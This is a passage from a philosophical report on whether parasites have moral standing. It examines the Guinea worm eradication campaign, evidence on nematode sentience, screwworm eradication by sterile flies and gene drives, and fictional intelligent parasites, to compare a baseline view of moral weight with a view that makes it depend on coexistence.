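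The Guinea worm is therefore an obligate parasite, but not of humans. In principle, people could protect themselves with wells, filters and well-cooked fish, and so coexist with the worm while it kept infecting dogs and baboons. The campaign also targets animal infections because infected dogs contaminate the water and so pass the worm to people, cats and other dogs, as Hopkins, Weiss and colleagues explain in *Progress Toward Eradication of Dracunculiasis (Guinea Worm Disease)*. Anyone who gives dogs moral standing has a further reason to support the campaign, since a meter-long worm coming out of a leg presumably hurts a dog too.

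### The argument

Dearnaley offered the worm as a counterexample to the claim that all sentient species should get some minimal moral weight. With its steps written out, the argument runs:

1. Guinea worms are sentient.
2. Nobody gives Guinea worms any positive moral weight.
3. People are right about this.
4. So some sentient beings have no moral weight.
5. According to the baseline view, every sentient being has some.
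6. So the baseline view is false.

If the first three claims are true, the argument refutes even the weak form of the baseline view, but it does not establish the contingent view. The worm might lack moral weight because its mind is too simple, for example, and not because we can't live with it.

Dearnaley infers the second claim, about people's attitudes, from how they behave. They applaud the campaign, and none of them would volunteer to carry a worm to keep the species alive. He suspects that even Jains and Buddhist monks would refuse.

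### Whether a Guinea worm feels anything

Most of what biologists know about nematode behavior comes from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a soil worm about a millimeter long. An adult hermaphrodite, the usual sex, has 302 neurons, compared with about a million in a honeybee. Biologists have mapped the connections between the worm's neurons.

*C. elegans* backs away from heat, harsh touch and harmful chemicals, and it learns to avoid the smell of bacteria that have made it ill. These reactions alone are weak evidence of pain, because a person with a severed spinal cord may pull back a foot from a pinprick without feeling anything.

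Two experiments found somewhat more complex responses to harm. Ghosh and colleagues (2016) put worms inside a ring of concentrated sugar solution, which draws water out of their bodies, and placed an attractive food smell outside it. Hungry worms were more willing to cross the ring than well-fed ones, so they did not simply retreat from harm. Tee and colleagues (2023) found that worms given an electric shock sped up and kept moving fast for minutes after the current stopped. This lasting change of state resembles fear more than a reflex does, though a thermostat-like mechanism that resets slowly could also produce it.

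Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects probably have experiences, but they excluded nematodes. They think experience requires a brain that combines information into a single model of the animal moving through its surroundings. A hungry ant can head back to where it found food before. A hungry nematode moves about more and searches at random, which suggests that it has no such model. Whether experience requires one is disputed, so this evidence makes experience in nematodes doubtful without ruling it out.

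Researchers usually decide which animals are conscious by looking for markers, such as learning or trading off a harm against a reward. In *"All Animals Are Conscious"* (2024), the philosopher Kristin Andrews pointed out that *C. elegans* shows several of the accepted markers, which leaves three options. We can accept that it is conscious, reject those markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews chose the third. She thinks that markers can't settle the question until we have a secure theory of consciousness, and that scientists are more likely to find one if they start by assuming that all animals are conscious.

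That may be good advice for a laboratory, because researchers who study only mammals could mistake some feature of mammals for a requirement of consciousness. But a working assumption is not evidence that any particular animal, such as the Guinea worm, is conscious.

Andrews, Birch and Sebo also organized the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024). Its signatories found "at least a realistic possibility" of conscious experience in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including at minimum octopuses, crabs and their relatives, and insects. Nematodes are not on the list, though the words "at minimum" leave room for them. In *Evaluating Animal Consciousness* (2025), the three philosophers defend using markers as evidence that can raise or lower our confidence that an animal is conscious.

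Much less is known about *Dracunculus*. Nobody seems to have mapped its nervous system or tested how it responds to injury. Its distant relative *Ascaris*, a human gut worm much larger than *C. elegans*, also has about 300 neurons, so the Guinea worm's length doesn't imply a bigger brain. A mature female's body is mostly filled with larvae. She travels through her host's tissues and releases the larvae on contact with water, but she doesn't have to search for food and has few threats to avoid. *C. elegans* does have to find its own food, so we can't infer from its abilities that she has the same ones.

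The first premise is therefore unproven, and the evidence that the worm is sentient is weaker than the evidence for insects. If even a small chance of sentience calls for some consideration, as Sebo holds, the worm may still be owed some. But Dearnaley's counterexample requires the worm to be sentient, because the baseline view already implies that a worm that feels nothing has no moral weight.

Human lice would have been a better example for him than the Guinea worm. They live only on people, and because they are insects, the New York Declaration implies a realistic possibility that they have experiences. Yet most parents comb lice out of a child's hair and kill them without qualms.

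However, better evidence of sentience may also change people's attitudes. People who give the Guinea worm no thought probably assume that it feels little or nothing. Suppose neuroscientists proved that a worm dropped into a jar of preservative suffers for an hour as a dog would. Many people would then want the clinic to kill it faster. Their present indifference is evidence against the baseline view only if they would remain indifferent after that discovery.

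### Schweitzer, Taylor and the Jains

The second premise is false as a claim about everyone. Sebo counts nematodes among the small animals whose combined welfare may matter a great deal, and he doesn't exempt the parasitic ones. Several earlier thinkers gave weight to organisms even simpler and more harmful than the Guinea worm. The Save the Guinea Worm Foundation, a website that appealed for volunteer hosts, isn't evidence against the premise because it was apparently a joke.

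Albert Schweitzer, a doctor who ran a hospital at Lambaréné in what is now Gabon, based his ethics on reverence for all life. In his autobiography, *Out of My Life and Thought* (1931), he wrote that he rejoiced at the new drugs for sleeping sickness, which spared him from watching patients die painfully. He kept giving the drugs, but each time he saw the germs under his microscope, he reflected that he was sacrificing one life to save another. The germs are single cells without nerves, so his regret can't have depended on thinking they suffer.

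Paul Taylor developed a stricter theory in *Respect for Nature* (1986). He held that every living organism has a good of its own, which it pursues whether or not it is aware of doing so, and that all organisms have equal inherent worth. His first principle for settling conflicts, self-defense, still permits us to destroy organisms, including parasites, that threaten our lives or basic health. We must first have taken reasonable care to avoid exposure to them, and we must use the means that harm them least. He compared such organisms to an attacker who is out of his mind, whom we may stop although he is not to blame.

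Taylor's theory is hard to accept as a whole, since few people believe a dandelion has the same worth as a child. But it shows that someone can give a parasite the highest possible standing and still approve of killing it.

Dearnaley proposed the Jains, members of an ancient Indian religion centered on nonviolence, as the test. According to the *Tattvārtha Sūtra*, a summary of doctrine that the main Jain sects share, a worm has two senses, touch and taste. It is one of the mobile creatures that even laypeople must not kill on purpose. The *Ācārāṅga Sūtra*, one of the oldest Jain scriptures, forbids a monk on his final fast to kill animals that feed on his flesh and blood, or even to rub the wound. In a story told by the fourteenth-century author Merutunga, the Jain king Kumārapāla punishes a merchant for crushing a louse by confiscating his wealth, which the king uses to build a shrine called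 the Louse Temple.

None of these texts requires anyone to swallow infected water, and a monk who endures the parasites he gets is not deliberately breeding them. So Dearnaley may still be right that no Jain would keep the species alive in his own leg. But he is wrong if he takes this to mean that Jains give parasites no weight. Jain teachers generally permit laypeople to use violence in self-defense when nothing else will work, much as Taylor does. Jains also have a long tradition of straining their drinking water through cloth to avoid harming the creatures in it, and of returning what they strain out to its source. Straining the water also protects the drinker against Guinea worm.

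A critic can reply that Schweitzer, Taylor and the Jains are too generous, since they also give weight to things that almost certainly feel nothing. That may be true, but Dearnaley would still have to show that they are mistaken about the worm, and he can't do that by pointing out that nobody disagrees with him.

### One worm against weeks of pain

People who have never read Schweitzer also support the campaign, and Dearnaley takes their support as a sign that they give the worm a weight of zero. We can check that inference with the formula from the beginning of the report.

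Suppose that one infection reduces a person's welfare by 600 units, through weeks of severe pain and lost work, and that preventing it deprives the worm of 100 units, the whole value of its life. For a creature with perhaps 300 neurons, 100 units is a generous figure. If allowing the infection scores 0, preventing it scores 600 − 100*w*, where *w* is the worm's weight and the person's weight is 1.

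| Weight of the worm | Allow the infection | Prevent it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 590 | Prevent it |
| 0.01 | 0 | 599 | Prevent it |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | Prevent it |

In every row, we ought to prevent the infection. That would be true even if the worm counted as much as a person, since prevention would still score 500. The worm would need more than six times a person's weight before we ought to let the infection happen. We should therefore expect nearly everyone who holds the baseline view to support the campaign, so support for it can't show that the worm's weight is zero.

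Our refusal to host the Guinea worm is also no evidence that it lacks moral standing. In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), Thomson imagined that you wake up in a hospital bed connected to a famous violinist, who will die unless he shares your kidneys for nine months. She thought you may disconnect yourself, even though he has as much right to life as anyone. If she is right, we may refuse a being the use of our bodies even when it has moral standing.

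### If every larva counts

The calculation so far includes only one worm. A female can carry up to 3 million larvae by common estimates. Suppose she releases 1 million, and each loses 1 unit of welfare if we prevent the infection. Prevention then scores 600 − 1,000,100*w*.

| Weight of each worm or larva | Allow the infection | Prevent it | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −99,410 | Allow it |
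| 0.01 | 0 | −9,401 | Allow it |
| 0.0001 | 0 | about 500 | Prevent it |
| 0 | 0 | 600 | Prevent it |

The verdict now changes at a moral weight of about 0.0006. Someone who gave each larva a hundredth of a person's weight and added up the larvae's losses would have to let the patient suffer. This is a much better argument for a weight of zero than the public's support for eradication, although it repeats the argument about ants on a smaller scale.

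The simplest answer is that the larvae do not lose 1 unit each. If the number of worms stays steady, each female leaves on average one daughter who lives to breed. Nearly all the other larvae die young, most of them within days, because no water flea eats them or no mammal swallows the flea. If the larvae feel anything, their brief lives may contain more distress than satisfaction, as Sebo suspects of many small animals. Preventing the infection would then spare them that distress, and counting them would strengthen the case for eradication. Nobody knows whether such a life is good or bad for the larva, so we learn very little by multiplying its value by a million.

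We probably can't exclude the larvae on the grounds that their nervous systems are even simpler than those of adults, since *C. elegans* hatches with 222 of its 302 neurons. A better reason to exclude them is that a filter stops most of them from ever existing, and the baseline view doesn't require us to create more creatures so that they can have good lives.

That reason fails once the worm has begun to emerge. MDLinx's treatment instructions include soaking the limb in water kept apart from the drinking supply, which encourages the worm to release its larvae where no water flea can eat them. If a nurse then pours a bucket of this water onto dry ground, thousands of larvae die. If their small claims added up without limit against the patient, the nurse might be doing something terrible.

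Limited aggregation avoids this result because a single larva has far too little at stake to count against weeks of severe pain. Giving the larvae zero weight also avoids it, but would make them irrelevant even to a choice between two equally safe buckets, one that kills them quickly and one that kills them slowly.

### Cruelty, least harm and regret

The main verdict is the same at any plausible weight for a single worm, so we have to look at smaller choices, as we did with the leopard.

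Suppose a health worker has drawn out a worm and is about to drop it into alcohol. The patient is already safe. A bystander asks to have the worm so that he can burn it inch by inch for fun. If the worm feels nothing, the request is merely unpleasant, so to test standing we have to assume that it would feel the burning. As before, we also set aside any effect on other people or on the bystander's character. Most people would probably still think he should leave the worm alone, most likely because burning it would hurt it. Someone who is sure that the worm has no moral weight has to say that the bystander may do as he likes.

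A reader may feel no such objection even after making all these stipulations. That would be some evidence for Dearnaley's third premise, though disgust makes that evidence hard to judge. The worm has no face and makes no sound, and we have just pictured it coming out of someone's leg.

The rule of least harm gives a more practical result. Health workers handle an emerging worm gently for the patient's sake, because a broken worm can cause severe inflammation. Extraction also does the worm little harm, because she is a female near the end of her life and dies after releasing her larvae. The methods of prevention differ more in the harm they do. Filters and wells keep larvae out of people without killing anything directly, whereas temephos kills the water fleas in a pond. The Carter Center reports that Ethiopia has carried out more than 9,000 temephos treatments a year since 2020.

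Water fleas are crustaceans, but the New York Declaration names only crabs and their close relatives among the crustaceans. If water fleas have even a slight chance of being sentient, their deaths may matter more than the worms' because so many more of them die. A defender of the baseline view should prefer wells and filters to temephos wherever they would protect people and dogs equally well, but can support temephos with a clear conscience elsewhere.

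Regret is the least informative test in this case. Schweitzer felt it, while most people intend to celebrate when the last worm dies. At a weight of 0.01, the worm's loss takes 1 unit from a gain of 600, and nobody would notice a regret that small. People can also celebrate while knowing that something was lost, as a crowd may at the end of a war in which soldiers died on the other side.

Dearnaley wrote that he would support freezing some of the worm's eggs, in case someone later finds a way to raise it in cloned human flesh that has no nerves. If the worm has no moral weight, its own good gives him no reason to want this. The Guinea worm releases live larvae, so a laboratory would have to freeze those instead of eggs. Biologists routinely freeze and revive young *C. elegans*, but that doesn't guarantee the method would work on a parasite.

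He may have another reason. Scientists might want to study the worm later, which would give it only loaned weight, or he may think a species is worth keeping whatever its members are like. Freezing larvae would serve only the survival of the species and would do nothing for the worms now inside dogs in Cameroon. If he were concerned for those worms' welfare, he would ask for them to have a quick death.

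## Eradicating a parasitic species and the value of species

Whether a parasite has moral standing is a different question from whether its species is worth keeping. Freezing Guinea worm larvae would preserve the species without benefiting any individual worm, and a campaign can end a species without killing or hurting any of its members in the wild. People who support eradication may have answered only the question about the species.

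### Ending a species by preventing births

The New World screwworm, despite its name, is a fly. The female lays her eggs in a wound or natural opening of a warm-blooded animal, and within hours the larvae hatch and burrow into the flesh. Unlike most maggots, they eat living tissue, and the growing wound attracts more flies and becomes infected. According to The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species*, screwworms can kill a healthy steer within weeks.

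Governments fight the screwworm fly by breeding millions of them, sterilizing the pupae with radiation, and releasing the adults from planes over infested areas. As Gibbs (2026) explains in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, a wild female that mates with a sterile male produces no viable offspring. Most females mate only once, so she rarely mates again with a fertile male.

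Edward Knipling, the American entomologist who proposed the method, showed with a simple model why it can finish off a population. Let *N* be the number of wild females, with as many wild males, and let *S* be the number of sterile males released in each generation. Let *R* be the factor by which the population would grow if every mating were fertile. If sterile males find mates as easily as wild ones, the next generation has

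*N*′ = *R* × *N* × *N* / (*N* + *S*)

females. Suppose that *R* is 5 and that planes release 9 million sterile males in each generation:

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Fertile matings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 10% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 18 | 5% |
| 3 | about 132,000 | 68 | 1.4% |
| 4 | about 9,500 | about 950 | 0.1% |
| 5 | about 50 | about 180,000 | almost none |
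| 6 | 0 | | |

The method works better as the wild flies become rarer, but it needs enough sterile flies at the start. In this example the population shrinks only if sterile males outnumber wild ones by more than four to one. With 3 million sterile males instead of 9 million, the population would grow to 1.25 million.

Each wild female in the table mates, lays eggs, and dies after a few weeks, just when she would have died anyway. The embryos in the infertile eggs stop developing before they have a nervous system, so they cannot suffer. The conservation biologists Michael Soulé and Bruce Wilcox wrote that "death is one thing; an end to birth is something else", and sterile flies end births without causing additional deaths among the wild flies.

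A defender of the baseline view could therefore give each wild fly as much weight as a person and still have no objection on the flies' behalf. The flies that would have hatched never exist, and the baseline view does not require us to create them. One could object that a female loses something when her eggs fail. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, for example, counts successful reproduction among an organism's own goals. But a fly leaves her eggs as soon as she lays them, and it is hard to see how their failure could feel bad to her.

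### A stronger test than the Guinea worm

Someone who gives the Guinea worm no weight can say that it probably feels nothing. That is harder to say about a fly, because insects are on the New York Declaration's list. Matilda Gibbons and colleagues (2022) assessed insects by eight criteria for pain, such as whether an animal trades off an injury against a reward, and found that adult flies met six. But most of this evidence comes from fruit flies, and the parasitic stage of the screwworm is the larva, for which the evidence is weaker. A fruit fly larva still has about 3,000 neurons, ten times as many as *C. elegans*.

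The victims also differ. The screwworm occasionally attacks people but mostly attacks cattle, dogs, horses and wild animals. In 2016 an outbreak in the Florida Keys killed more than 130 Key deer, an endangered subspecies with fewer than a thousand members. Support for eradicating the screwworm is therefore based less on human self-defense and more on concern for other animals.

The fly is now back in the United States. Releases of sterile flies were thought to have eliminated it there in 1966, but The Daily Beast's *Flesh-eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* reports 95,000 US cases in 1972. Later campaigns pushed the fly south as far as Panama, where a permanent barrier of sterile flies held it until an outbreak in 2023. *USDA Confirms Presence of New World Screwworm in the United States*, a notice from the federal animal health service (APHIS), reports that inspectors found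 larvae in the navel area of a three-week-old Texas calf in June 2026.

CIDRAP's *Quick takes* reported 45 detections by August, only five of them active. The outbreak then accelerated. KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026) counts 191 infestations in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona by November 29, including 104 in November. Only two were in wild animals, both elk, but this probably understates the harm to wildlife, because wild elk, unlike ranchers' cattle, are rarely inspected.

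Mexico has more than 1,500 active screwworm cases. *Veracruz acumula más de 3 mil 400 casos de gusano barrenador* (Ortega, 2026) reports that officials have found 3,454 cases in the state of Veracruz this year, and that a legislator said two people had died there. *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) describes a shortage of sterile flies that is hampering the American response. A plant that can supply 300 million a week should open in Texas in April.

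### Three candidates for extinction

Sterile flies have so far removed the screwworm from only parts of its range. In *Deliberate extinction by genome modification*, an essay in *Science*, Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues (2025) asked whether eradicating a species worldwide could be justified. The nineteen authors included ethicists, ecologists and an entomologist who develops genetically modified screwworms. They discussed three cases.

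The screwworm still lives across most of South America, where releasing enough sterile flies to eradicate it would probably cost too much. Genetic modification could make the releases cheaper. In one modified strain, female larvae survive only if their food contains the antibiotic tetracycline, so a factory can produce only males by leaving the drug out. Sterilizing males takes less radiation than sterilizing females, so the males are healthier and more likely to mate. Breeders could also release these males without sterilizing them, and their daughters would die young. A gene drive, which passes a modification to nearly all offspring, could spread the trait through the wild population over many generations.

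The authors' argument for extinction rests mainly on the suffering of the fly's victims, particularly farm animals, for whom people have a special responsibility. They also mention food security and the slow, painful deaths of infected people. They weigh these reasons against any value the species has in itself and its possible services in feeding predators and limiting deer numbers. They consider these services limited because the fly's disappearance from North and Central America had no known substantial effect on the environment. Most of the group found the case for extinction compelling.

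The mosquitoes of the *Anopheles gambiae* complex carry malaria, which kills more than half a million people a year. Kaebnick and colleagues think the argument for their extinction is arguably stronger than the argument for the screwworm's, but they do not endorse extinction, because people can get rid of malaria without getting rid of the mosquitoes. Bed nets, vaccines and better health care can interrupt the life cycle of *Plasmodium*, the parasite that causes the disease, and a gene drive might make the mosquitoes unable to carry it. It may still be necessary to suppress the mosquitoes temporarily and locally in Africa.

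House mice, black rats and Norway rats that people have introduced to islands threaten endangered birds there. A gene drive that made most offspring the same sex could remove the rodents from an island with less cruelty than traps and poison. But if a few modified rats escaped, the drive might spread to the mainland and endanger the whole species. The authors reject even local use of such a drive if the risk of global extinction is more than negligible.

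They conclude that deliberate extinction might occasionally be acceptable, "but only extremely rarely". They distinguish the screwworm from the mosquito by whether extinction is necessary. In the later essay for The Hastings Center, four of them write that nothing except eliminating the screwworm can relieve the suffering it causes. This claim is too strong, because medicines can treat infected animals, and the barrier in Panama protected a continent for years while the species survived elsewhere. The outbreak of 2023 supports their case better, since it suggests that only complete eradication would be a permanent solution. Even then, the species might survive in captivity, because their definition of full extinction doesn't count flies in holding facilities.

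### Whether dislike of parasites drives the judgment

Kaebnick and colleagues worry that a dislike of parasites, or a disregard for supposedly lower forms of life, may influence people's willingness to eradicate the screwworm. Many conservationists say that all species have equal value, whatever people feel about them. On that view, eradicating a species of fly should require reasons as strong as those for eradicating a species of deer.

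Kaebnick returned to the worry in The Hastings Center's *Flesh-eating Worms Grab Attention. How Should Attention Affect Policy?*, written after the fly reached Texas. He describes showing audiences pictures of infested flesh. He thinks the pictures help people understand how much the animals suffer, because part of understanding suffering is responding to it with the right emotion. But they can also overwhelm people, so he recommends slower decisions and formal deliberation that exposes people to other points of view. He also fears that an exception for the screwworm could lead governments to accept weaker reasons for eradicating other species, such as an industry's profits.

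Disgust alone does not explain what the authors concluded about the screwworm, because many people find rats disgusting and the authors still refused to risk the extinction of rats. But they may have been more careful with rats because rats are mammals. A better test is to imagine a small, pretty bird that lays its eggs in the wounds of calves and whose chicks eat the calves alive. If we would look much harder for a way to keep the bird, some of our readiness to eliminate the fly comes from how it looks.

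### What a species is worth apart from its members

The baseline view gives standing to individuals, so it provides no direct reason to preserve a species. The last screwworm on Earth would have the same standing as one of a billion. In *The ethics of species extinctions*, Wienhues, Baard and colleagues make this point about individual-centered theories in general. Such theories can explain why the harm animals suffer on the way to extinction is bad, but most cannot explain why extinction is bad in itself. Anyone who wants to save the last panda before an equally sick brown bear needs to appeal to some value beyond the standing of the two animals.

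Holmes Rolston, one of the founders of environmental ethics, argued that the species itself has that value. He saw a species as a form of life that maintains itself through its members over millions of years, and he called extinction caused by humans a "superkilling". Lawrence Johnson went further and argued that a species has interests of its own. Critics reply that a species has no point of view, and that it is unclear what could be good or bad for it apart from what is good or bad for its members.

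Ronald Sandler makes the more modest claim that some species have value because people care about them for their own sake, either as a preference or as part of their deepest commitments. This explains why losing the blue whale would be terrible, but it gives little reason to value the screwworm, which people regard as one of the worst pests wherever it lives. As Kaebnick and colleagues recognize, any intrinsic value the screwworm has must belong to it simply because it is a species, and philosophers dispute whether that kind of value exists.

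Even people who believe in such value allow exceptions. According to Wienhues and colleagues, Rolston accepted one for mosquitoes that carry malaria, which seems to make him more willing to end those species than the *Science* authors are. If the value of a species can be outweighed in this way, it works much like a pro tanto reason to keep that kind of creature in existence. Someone could accept this reason while giving every individual creature of that kind a moral weight of zero.

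### The case for conserving parasites

Some biologists think that conservation has neglected parasites. Donald Windsor gave them their slogan in the title of a short article, "Equal Rights for Parasites" (1995). *An interdisciplinary approach to improving conservation outcomes for parasites* (Brown, 2025) cites the article among the early works in the field. The slogan makes more sense as a demand that conservationists protect parasite species as they protect other species than as a literal claim that a tapeworm has the same rights as the child it lives in.

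In *A global parasite conservation plan*, Carlson, Hopkins and colleagues (2020) set twelve goals for a decade of research, advocacy and management. They warned that losing thousands or even millions of parasite species could have major effects on how ecosystems function. Parasites help to cycle nutrients and limit wildlife populations, according to an announcement of the plan by NCEAS, an ecological research center in California. The announcement cites an estimate that one in three parasite species might be at risk of extinction within 50 years. Scientists have described fewer than 10 per cent of parasite species, and the plan aims to raise that share to half.

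These arguments are mostly about what parasites do for other organisms. A member of the team, quoted by the World Economic Forum (2020), said that we are losing "parasites and the functions they serve". If a parasite keeps a deer population from stripping a forest, we have a reason to keep it for the sake of the deer and the forest. The parasite then has something like loaned weight, which it would lose if another species could do the same work. The argument also depends on the particular parasite, so it gives us little reason to keep the screwworm if ecosystems do well without it.

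The California condor's louse is a better test of whether a parasite species matters in itself. When conservationists brought the last wild condors into captivity in the 1980s, they treated the birds for parasites, and a species of chewing louse that lived only on condors apparently died out as a result. Such lice feed mainly on feathers and rarely harm a healthy bird, and probably no ecosystem depended on this one. Anyone who regrets its loss must therefore value the species itself, or what scientists could have learned from it.

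The treatment killed individual lice, probably with little benefit to the condors, so someone who gives lice a small moral weight has a reason to object even if the species was thriving elsewhere. People most likely overlooked the lice because they were lice. The contingent view has trouble explaining why nobody spared them, since they could live with condors, and with us, without gravely harming anyone.

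### What eradication shows about the two views

The campaign against malaria could end a species of *Plasmodium*, but it does not test either view. The parasite is a single cell without nerves, so it is not a candidate for sentience, and the baseline view gives it no standing. A defender of alliances gives it no weight either.

Support for eradicating the screwworm fits both ideas, for much the same reasons as support for the Guinea worm campaign does, so it doesn't test either one. Kaebnick and colleagues do not list the flies' welfare among the reasons against extinction. They may give the flies no moral weight, or they may only think that the method they discuss deprives the flies of nothing.

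Their judgment about mosquitoes is equally ambiguous. Without *Plasmodium*, *Anopheles* mosquitoes would be much less dangerous to live with, so someone who bases moral weight on feasible coexistence could spare them as readily as someone who values species. The case of the rats is more informative. The authors consider it an advantage of a gene drive that it would be more humane than poison, even though the rats are destroying rare birds and cannot agree to stop. If rats had no moral weight until they stopped doing damage, the pain of poisoning them would be no reason to prefer the gene drive, except perhaps for the sake of people troubled by that pain. This is slight evidence that people give even a destructive animal some standing.

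The sterile flies are the best test of whether moral weight depends on coexistence. According to Ortega, the joint US-Mexican program aims to release 200 million of them a week, or about 10 billion a year. These flies cannot produce larvae, and they protect cattle. On Dearnaley's account, a tiger regains moral weight once it is safely in a zoo, so a fly in a breeding plant should have at least as good a claim to it. Yet the *Science* essay discusses the cost of rearing the flies and never their welfare. The danger that wild screwworms pose cannot explain this omission. A likelier explanation is doubt about whether flies feel anything.

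If flies do feel something, then on the baseline view we should ask whether crowding or radiation distresses them, and choose gentler methods where they work as well. If the flies are distressed, that might strengthen the case for complete extinction, because as long as screwworms survive in South America, someone has to keep breeding and irradiating flies to hold them back. That would stop once the species was gone.

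## Parasites that can think

Most judgments about worms and flies depend partly on a guess about what those animals feel. Philosophers and novelists have imagined parasites that can tell us what they feel. A thinking parasite can also bargain, so we can distinguish a being that cannot live with us from one that refuses to. And its life may be as rich as ours, so we can't settle the matter by pointing out how little it has to lose, as we could with the Guinea worm.

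### The violinist

The simplest case is Thomson's story of an unconscious violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months. The Society of Music Lovers has kidnapped you because only you have the right blood type, and has plugged his circulation into yours. Thomson thought you may unplug yourself.

Suppose he would lose 1,000 units of welfare by dying and you would lose 100 by spending nine months in bed. By the formula from the beginning of the report, you should stay unless his weight is below 0.1. Yet people who would let you leave don't think he counts for less than a tenth of a person, so their reason must be something other than his weight. Thomson's explanation is that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body, which only that person can grant.

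Thomson then supposed that the violinist needed your kidneys for only an hour, with no risk to your health. She thought refusing would be indecent but not unjust. She denied that he gains a right to your kidneys when helping him becomes easy, because she found it "rather a shocking idea" that people's rights should fade as they become harder to respect. On the strong contingent view, a being's whole moral weight can disappear in roughly this way.

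Thomson also held that you may detach yourself from the violinist even if this kills him, but that you may not slit his throat if he survives.

### "Bloodchild"

Octavia Butler's *Bloodchild* (1984) describes the Tlic, intelligent creatures with long, many-limbed bodies, who cannot breed without hosts. The human characters, called Terrans, live on the Tlic's planet, having fled people who would have killed or enslaved them. A Tlic lays her eggs in a living body. The grubs drink the host's blood, and if nobody cuts them out in time, they eat the host. Local animals once served as hosts, but they began killing most of the eggs. The young survive more often in Terrans and grow larger.

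The two species reached their present arrangement through violence. The Tlic used to pen Terrans together and breed them like livestock. Terrans shot Tlic, and there are stories that the Tlic wiped out whole families in reprisal. Now the Terrans have their own territory, the Preserve, and Tlic join human families and wait years for a host to grow up. But Terrans may not own guns, and a boy who tries to run away finds he has nowhere to go.

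The narrator, Gan, has belonged to a Tlic official named T'Gatoi since he was born. On the night she is to implant her first egg in him, he helps her cut grubs out of a man who is conscious for part of the operation. Afterward Gan puts a hidden rifle under his own chin and complains that nobody asks the hosts. T'Gatoi asks him, but if he refuses, she will implant the egg in his sister that night. He agrees, partly to protect his sister and partly because he wants to keep T'Gatoi for himself. He tells her, "There is risk, Gatoi, in dealing with a partner," and insists that his family keep the rifle.

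The arrangement is only partly negotiated, and Gan consents under pressure. It also raises a problem for the idea of feasible coexistence, because Terrans and Tlic have lived together for generations even though being cut open is a grave harm. We should probably make an exception for harm that someone accepts freely, as a living kidney donor does, but Gan's choice was probably not free enough to qualify.

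### The Yeerks

In K. A. Applegate's *Animorphs*, a children's novel series published from 1996 to 2001, the Yeerks are intelligent slugs that crawl in through a host's ear and wrap themselves around the brain. A Yeerk reads its host's memories and controls the host's every movement, while the host remains conscious and helpless. Every three days the Yeerk has to leave the host and feed in a pool.

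Yeerks can live in the pool without a host, so they are not obligate parasites, but there they are nearly blind and can do very little. In one book, a Yeerk called Aftran, who controls a small girl, asks a human named Cassie whether she would accept such a life herself. Cassie agrees to be trapped in the body of a caterpillar if Aftran will free the girl, and Aftran does. Aftran later helps lead a movement of Yeerks who reject taking hosts by force. Other Yeerks recruit willing humans through a front organization, but they do so to conquer the rest of humanity.

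Individual Yeerks differ in whether their hosts consent and in how guilty they are. A rule that gave every Yeerk the same moral weight would treat Aftran like the commanders she opposes.

### The Babyeaters

In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the first part of Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), a human starship meets crystalline aliens who eat their own children. The story has no parasites. A parent may have a hundred children, of whom one survives. The children can talk, and they protest and scream as the adults eat them. The practice began because there was too little food for all of them. Once the aliens had advanced technology, they could have limited births instead, but chose not to because they regard the sacrifice as the center of morality, and their word for "good" literally means "to eat children".

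The Babyeaters do no harm to humans. They are the weaker side and open contact with their defenses down. Living beside them would be physically easy but, for most of the crew, morally unbearable. The case therefore distinguishes beings that endanger us from beings whose conduct we can't tolerate.

### What the two views imply

The four cases differ as follows:

| Case | Consent | Harm | Alternatives | Responsibility | Can keep a promise |
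|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violinist | None | Nine months in bed | None | None | Not while unconscious |
| Tlic | Under pressure | Surgery, with a risk of death | Animal hosts, in which most eggs die | For the terms, not for the need | Yes |
| Yeerks | Usually none | Loss of all control of one's body | Willing hosts, or life in a pool | Full for most, less for dissenters | Some do |
| Babyeaters | None from the children | Death of 99 children in 100 | Fewer births | Full, though evolution shaped their feelings | Probably |

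On the baseline view, all of these beings and their victims have standing. You may disconnect yourself from the violinist, Terrans may resist a Tlic who takes a host by force, and the Yeerks' enemies may kill a Yeerk if there is no gentler way to free its host.

The contingent view mostly permits the same acts. The violinist belongs to our society and will soon take part in it again, so he counts. Defenders of the coexistence test have good reason to apply it to groups, because if they applied it to individuals, a violinist who needed your kidneys for life would have no weight at all. The Tlic count because Terrans have a working peace with them. Yeerks who enslave people count for almost nothing until they stop, while those who want peace are potential allies.

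The two views' reasons differ most in "Bloodchild". On the baseline view, the Tlic wronged the Terrans by keeping them in pens. On the strong contingent view, the Tlic were at most slow to notice a better bargain. If the Terrans had been unable to shoot back, the Tlic might not have made even that mistake.

The Babyeaters are closer to a case where the two views lead to different actions. If moral weight is a strategy for cooperation, humans should make peace with the adults, who can cooperate, and rescuing the children would probably wreck that peace. The baseline view gives us a reason to rescue the children, since they are sentient and beg not to die. But we would have to weigh that reason against the deaths a war would cause on both sides, so someone who holds the baseline view might also leave the Babyeaters alone.

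### The last of a hostile species

To get a clear difference in action, we need a harmless being from a species with which no alliance was ever possible. One example would be the last parasite left after a long war with a species as intelligent as the Tlic that always killed its hosts and broke every truce we offered. She is too old to breed, and she lives in a sealed tank on a remote station with one human keeper. She still refuses to promise anything. Nobody but the keeper knows she is alive, and nobody would care.

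The keeper can leave her heater on, which is 1 unit of trouble for him, or turn it off and let her freeze slowly, which does her 200 units of harm. He should leave it on if her weight is above 0.005. He would also enjoy watching her freeze, but on the baseline view his enjoyment comes nowhere near justifying it. On the strong contingent view she has no weight, so he may do either.

This case is harder for the contingent view than the case of the dying soldier discussed earlier. The soldier's country may one day make peace, and an army needs a general rule about prisoners. Neither consideration applies to the last parasite, because she has no country and will have no successors to whom a rule could apply.

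Dearnaley's remarks support both answers. She counts if we treat her like his captured tiger, but not if we apply his rule for species that can never be allies. He could resolve the conflict by basing moral weight on feasible coexistence instead of alliance. We can coexist with a prisoner in a tank, so she would count.

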